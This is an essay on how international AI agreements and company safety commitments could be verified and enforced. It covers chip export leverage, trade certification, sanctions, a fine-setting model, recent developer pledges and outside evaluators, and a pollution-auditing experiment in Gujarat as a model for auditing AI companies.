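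Many American critics expect China to cheat on any agreement it signs. They can point to September 2015, when Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but in 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China was well outside the agreement. On AI, Bessent similarly argues that America's technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

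Proponents answer that the 2015 promise had no monitors, and that countries usually want monitors because they expect the other side to cheat. The Soviet Union did cheat, and the United States still found it worthwhile to count Soviet missiles. This argument is persuasive only if the monitors would notice cheating in time. A hidden missile force takes years to build, but a government that already owns the chips could break a limit on training within months, so monitors who took a year to become suspicious would be of little use.

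China also distrusts the United States, which left the Iran deal while Iran was complying. The latest chip restrictions came two days before Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. There, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Inspectors would need access to data centres in Texas as well as in Guizhou, and the American government has shown no more sign than the Chinese government of wanting to grant it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told AFP before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

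## What rewards and penalties could hold AI commitments in place

If inspectors caught a country carrying out a forbidden training run, other governments would need some benefit they could withdraw. Under the main proposals, countries that comply would get advanced chips, access to markets and a share of AI's benefits, while the rest would risk sanctions or sabotage.

Three proposals supply most of the detail. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies lead a group whose members regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which public AI safety institutes would test every model above a compute threshold and governments would have to pause any project whose risk the institutes found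 unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, until developers can safely build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.

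### Chips

A few countries control the supply of advanced chips. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines they require. O'Keefe's plan depends on this control, because its main penalty is expulsion, which would cut a country off from frontier hardware and software. To impose that penalty, the United States would need Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to stop selling too, and O'Keefe expects these allies to want procedures that restrain the group's stronger members.

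Suppliers can deliver chips in instalments but cannot easily take them back. Suppose a country receives 10,000 H100s a year and each lasts five years, so that it has 50,000 after five years. If the supplier then stops, the country will still have 40,000 one year later, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in about ten weeks, based on the earlier figures. Renting out chips in a foreign data centre avoids this problem because the owner can end the customer's access the same day.

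In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members could own chips capable of dangerous work, and any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could expel the inspectors and keep the chips, though this would immediately reveal its intentions. They estimate that if governments scrapped existing chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

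Stopping sales also hurts the seller. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research organisation, warned that overly tight controls would cut American technology companies off from major foreign markets and probably slow AI development. It still recommended using chips as leverage over "geopolitical swing states". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended continuing to build secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards. Such partnerships give Washington something it can threaten to withdraw, but American companies with billions invested in a Gulf data centre would lobby hard against withdrawal.

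### Customers

Access to customers is easier to withdraw than hardware. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Each government controls its own market, and sales bring in money continuously, so an exporter always has future income to lose. The restrictions would also hurt the importing country, because its businesses would lose tools they relied on.

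However, if a certificate covered a whole country, every developer there could lose its foreign customers because one cheated. This would give the country's government a strong reason to police its developers, but other governments would hesitate to withdraw the certificate over a small breach, the same difficulty that snapback had with Iran. Certifying each developer separately would allow smaller penalties.

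Scholefield and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. This is mildly encouraging for AI agreements, but exporters usually want what trade treaties require, while few AI developers want a limit on training. Trade restrictions would also have little effect on a secret military model, because it has no customers.

### Shared benefits

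O'Keefe proposes that the countries that gain most from AI share the benefits with other members, especially poorer ones. He suggests that recipients choose from several forms of help, which differ greatly in how much the giver could take back.

| Benefit | What the recipient keeps if the giver stops |
|---|---|
| Use of a model hosted abroad | The work already done with it |
| Reserved capacity in a foreign data centre | The work already done with it |
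| A data centre in the recipient's country | The building, and the chips until they wear out |
| A copy of a model's weights | The model, permanently |
| Training and help adapting models | The skills |
| Cash | Whatever has arrived |

O'Keefe warns that a country might leave the agreement and keep the shared chips or weights. The safest benefits for the giver are therefore those that leave the recipient most dependent, which poorer countries may resent. They could also turn to China, which may offer technology with fewer conditions. Once hospitals rely on a foreign model, switching it off would hurt patients, so the giver would face the Samaritan's dilemma.

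Governments could also pay individual researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, some of whom would lose their jobs under a ban on frontier research. As a precedent, they mention the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion. Governments could easily stop the salaries, but doing so would be risky because the researchers would still know how to build the forbidden systems.

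### Sanctions and sabotage

Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, countries could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. Any large economy can impose sanctions and lift them in stages, though sanctions also hurt its own trade. Sabotage and military strikes are much harder to reverse, and against a nuclear power they could start a war that nobody could limit.

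Under their draft, the parties would presume that anyone developing AI beyond the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so they would not have to prove intent. This would also treat a company that had miscounted its operations the same as a government racing to build superintelligence. A false alarm ended a profitable deal in the worked example, but here it could lead to an attack. The draft includes a procedure for settling disputes first, but this would take time, and fear of a fast-moving project would push governments to act quickly.

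### Why Washington and Beijing are hard to pay

Aid influenced El Salvador's government because the government needed money that Washington controlled. The United States and China have their own money, chip designers and AI companies, and nobody is in a position to give them aid. In this respect they are more like UNITA, which had its own income from diamonds, than Renamo, which relied on a donor trust fund.

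Countries may also expect to gain far more from cheating. In the worked example, the gain from cheating was 10, and an agreement and a reward worth 2 each were enough to deter it. If the gain were 100, perhaps because the winner expected a lasting military advantage, the agreement and reward together would have to be worth 37 a year. No outsider could pay that much, so most of it would have to come from what each country gains under the agreement when the other holds back.

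Washington could offer to relax its chip controls, which China would value. But doing so would strengthen America's main rival, and the offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve. After the US withdrawal from the Iran deal, China would also doubt that the offer would last. China refines most of the world's rare earths and could promise a steadier supply, but American manufacturers also doubt that such supply would last and are looking for other sources.

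Scher and colleagues rely instead on fear of extinction. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of it should persuade both governments to stop, but admit that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. A leader who thinks the danger is slight will see the agreement mainly as a lost lead. By their estimate, the United States could pause alone for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

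The draft would also give the two countries control of enforcement. They would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, which must unanimously approve any challenge inspection. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which no single country can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each would still gather its own intelligence and receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned. If one caught the other cheating, its surest response would be to resume training, the kind of restoration that Iklé thought too weak to deter anyone.

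Rewards are more likely to work with other countries. Few of them could build frontier models without imported chips, and many would lose a lot by staying outside a system that both the United States and China supported.

### Joining and obeying

A rule can fail because members cheat or because nobody joins. A simple model published online in 2026 separates the two. A developer can join and obey, join and secretly cheat, or stay out and receive 0. Membership is worth B, and obeying the rules costs C. A cheat avoids that cost, gains a further G and spends H on hiding the violation. Enforcers impose a fine F on a cheat with probability p, and on an honest member, by mistake, with probability f. The payoffs are:

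- join and obey: B − C − fF
- join and cheat: B + G − H − pF

A member does better by obeying than by cheating if

(p − f)F > G + C − H,

and an honest developer does better by joining than by staying out if

B − C > fF.

The fine has to be large enough to deter cheating, the first condition, and small enough that honest developers still join, the second. In the model's example, where amounts might be in billions of euros, B is 0.48, C is 0.20, G is 0.35 and H is 0.10, with p at 50 per cent and f at 6 per cent. Any fine between about 1.02 and 4.67 then meets both conditions. A fine above this range still deters cheating but discourages honest developers from joining, because they might have to pay it by mistake. If p rises to 75 per cent, the smallest fine that works falls to 0.65 and the largest stays the same, so better detection makes cheating easier to deter without discouraging honest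 developers.

This last result depends on changing one number at a time. In practice, closer monitoring costs more, exposes more secrets and produces more false alarms. Suppose that raising p to 75 per cent also raises f to 15 per cent and the cost of obeying to 0.30. Only fines between 0.92 and 1.20 would then work. The model's baseline fine of 1.46, which was acceptable before, would now keep honest developers out. At the original detection rate and costs, no fine works once f is above about 19 per cent.

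The agreement is also vulnerable because the largest workable fine depends on the value of staying out. Chip controls would make that value negative and allow much heavier fines. But if staying out were worth 0.20, because an outsider could overtake rivals who had slowed down, the largest workable fine would fall from 4.67 to 1.33.

Membership also becomes more valuable as more of the industry joins. At the baseline fine, a developer gains by joining only if the system already covers more than 36 per cent of frontier capacity. Even with no fine, the system would have to cover 25 per cent, so the first members would need a subsidy or an order from their government.

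The model covers a single decision by one developer and assumes that the enforcer can collect the fine. That assumption is reasonable for a company selling in Europe, but not for the United States or China, which nobody can fine.

### What companies have promised

Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. The company judged its own compliance and could rewrite the policy. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released its first model under the policy's third safety level without defining the fourth level as fully as it had originally promised. A company spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a later revision.

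Another revision, in force from 24 February 2026, removed Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for this change, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the old pledge was meant for times when pausing would hurt the company, and no outsider could penalize Anthropic for dropping it.

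In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like that of its own staff, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first arrangement, announced on 15 October. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted text.

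Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access is comparable, but a bank does not choose its inspectors, and they work for an authority that can penalise it. Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish its findings. Publication may still matter if customers, investors or legislators respond, though shelling continued in Ukraine during the years when the OSCE published its findings daily.

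The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is similarly weak because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside audits, but a company with a bad audit would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

Laws can go further by making audits mandatory, as Illinois has done by passing an audit law for AI developers. The effect of such a law will depend on who picks the auditor and how the state responds to a bad report.

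The European Union has the clearest penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its global annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's court, which should reduce the risk that they pay one imposed by mistake. It is unclear whether the Commission would impose a large fine on an American company, because the US government might retaliate with tariffs.

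### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. In 1996, for example, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to submit yearly audits, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. In interviews, factory representatives and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

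In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

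Under the old system, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings nearly halves it. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

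Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit.

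The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the second checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Could AI auditors work the same way?

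The conflict of interest is much the same at an AI company. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the company's permission to come back, so it has a reason to avoid offending the company. Under a Gujarat-style system, developers would pay into a common fund, a public body would assign the evaluators, and a second team would repeat some of their tests without warning.

Repeating the tests would be the hardest part to copy. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two competent teams can disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous because they asked it different questions. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team could therefore penalize those who found a danger the second team missed. Evaluators could start by repeating only tests with a clear procedure and checking simple facts, such as whether the company tested the model it released.

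Random assignment would also be difficult because there are so few evaluators. The Gujarat experiment involved 42 auditing firms in its first year, and each visit took about a day. But few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and every new team that enters a company is another possible source of leaks. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal to divide the work, in which private auditors would run standard tests from outside and public evaluators with security clearance would examine the inside of the model. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China place their own auditors in high-risk organisations. An auditor from a rival power would have little reason to be lenient, but the company's government would suspect the auditor of spying.

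Independent auditors would probably make reports about AI companies more honest even without new penalties. But the companies might not behave differently, since the plants in Gujarat that cut their pollution were the ones the regulator was likely to shut down. No company faces a comparable threat under the White House accord. But the European Commission can order a model off the market, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require governments to halt a model's development after a bad finding.
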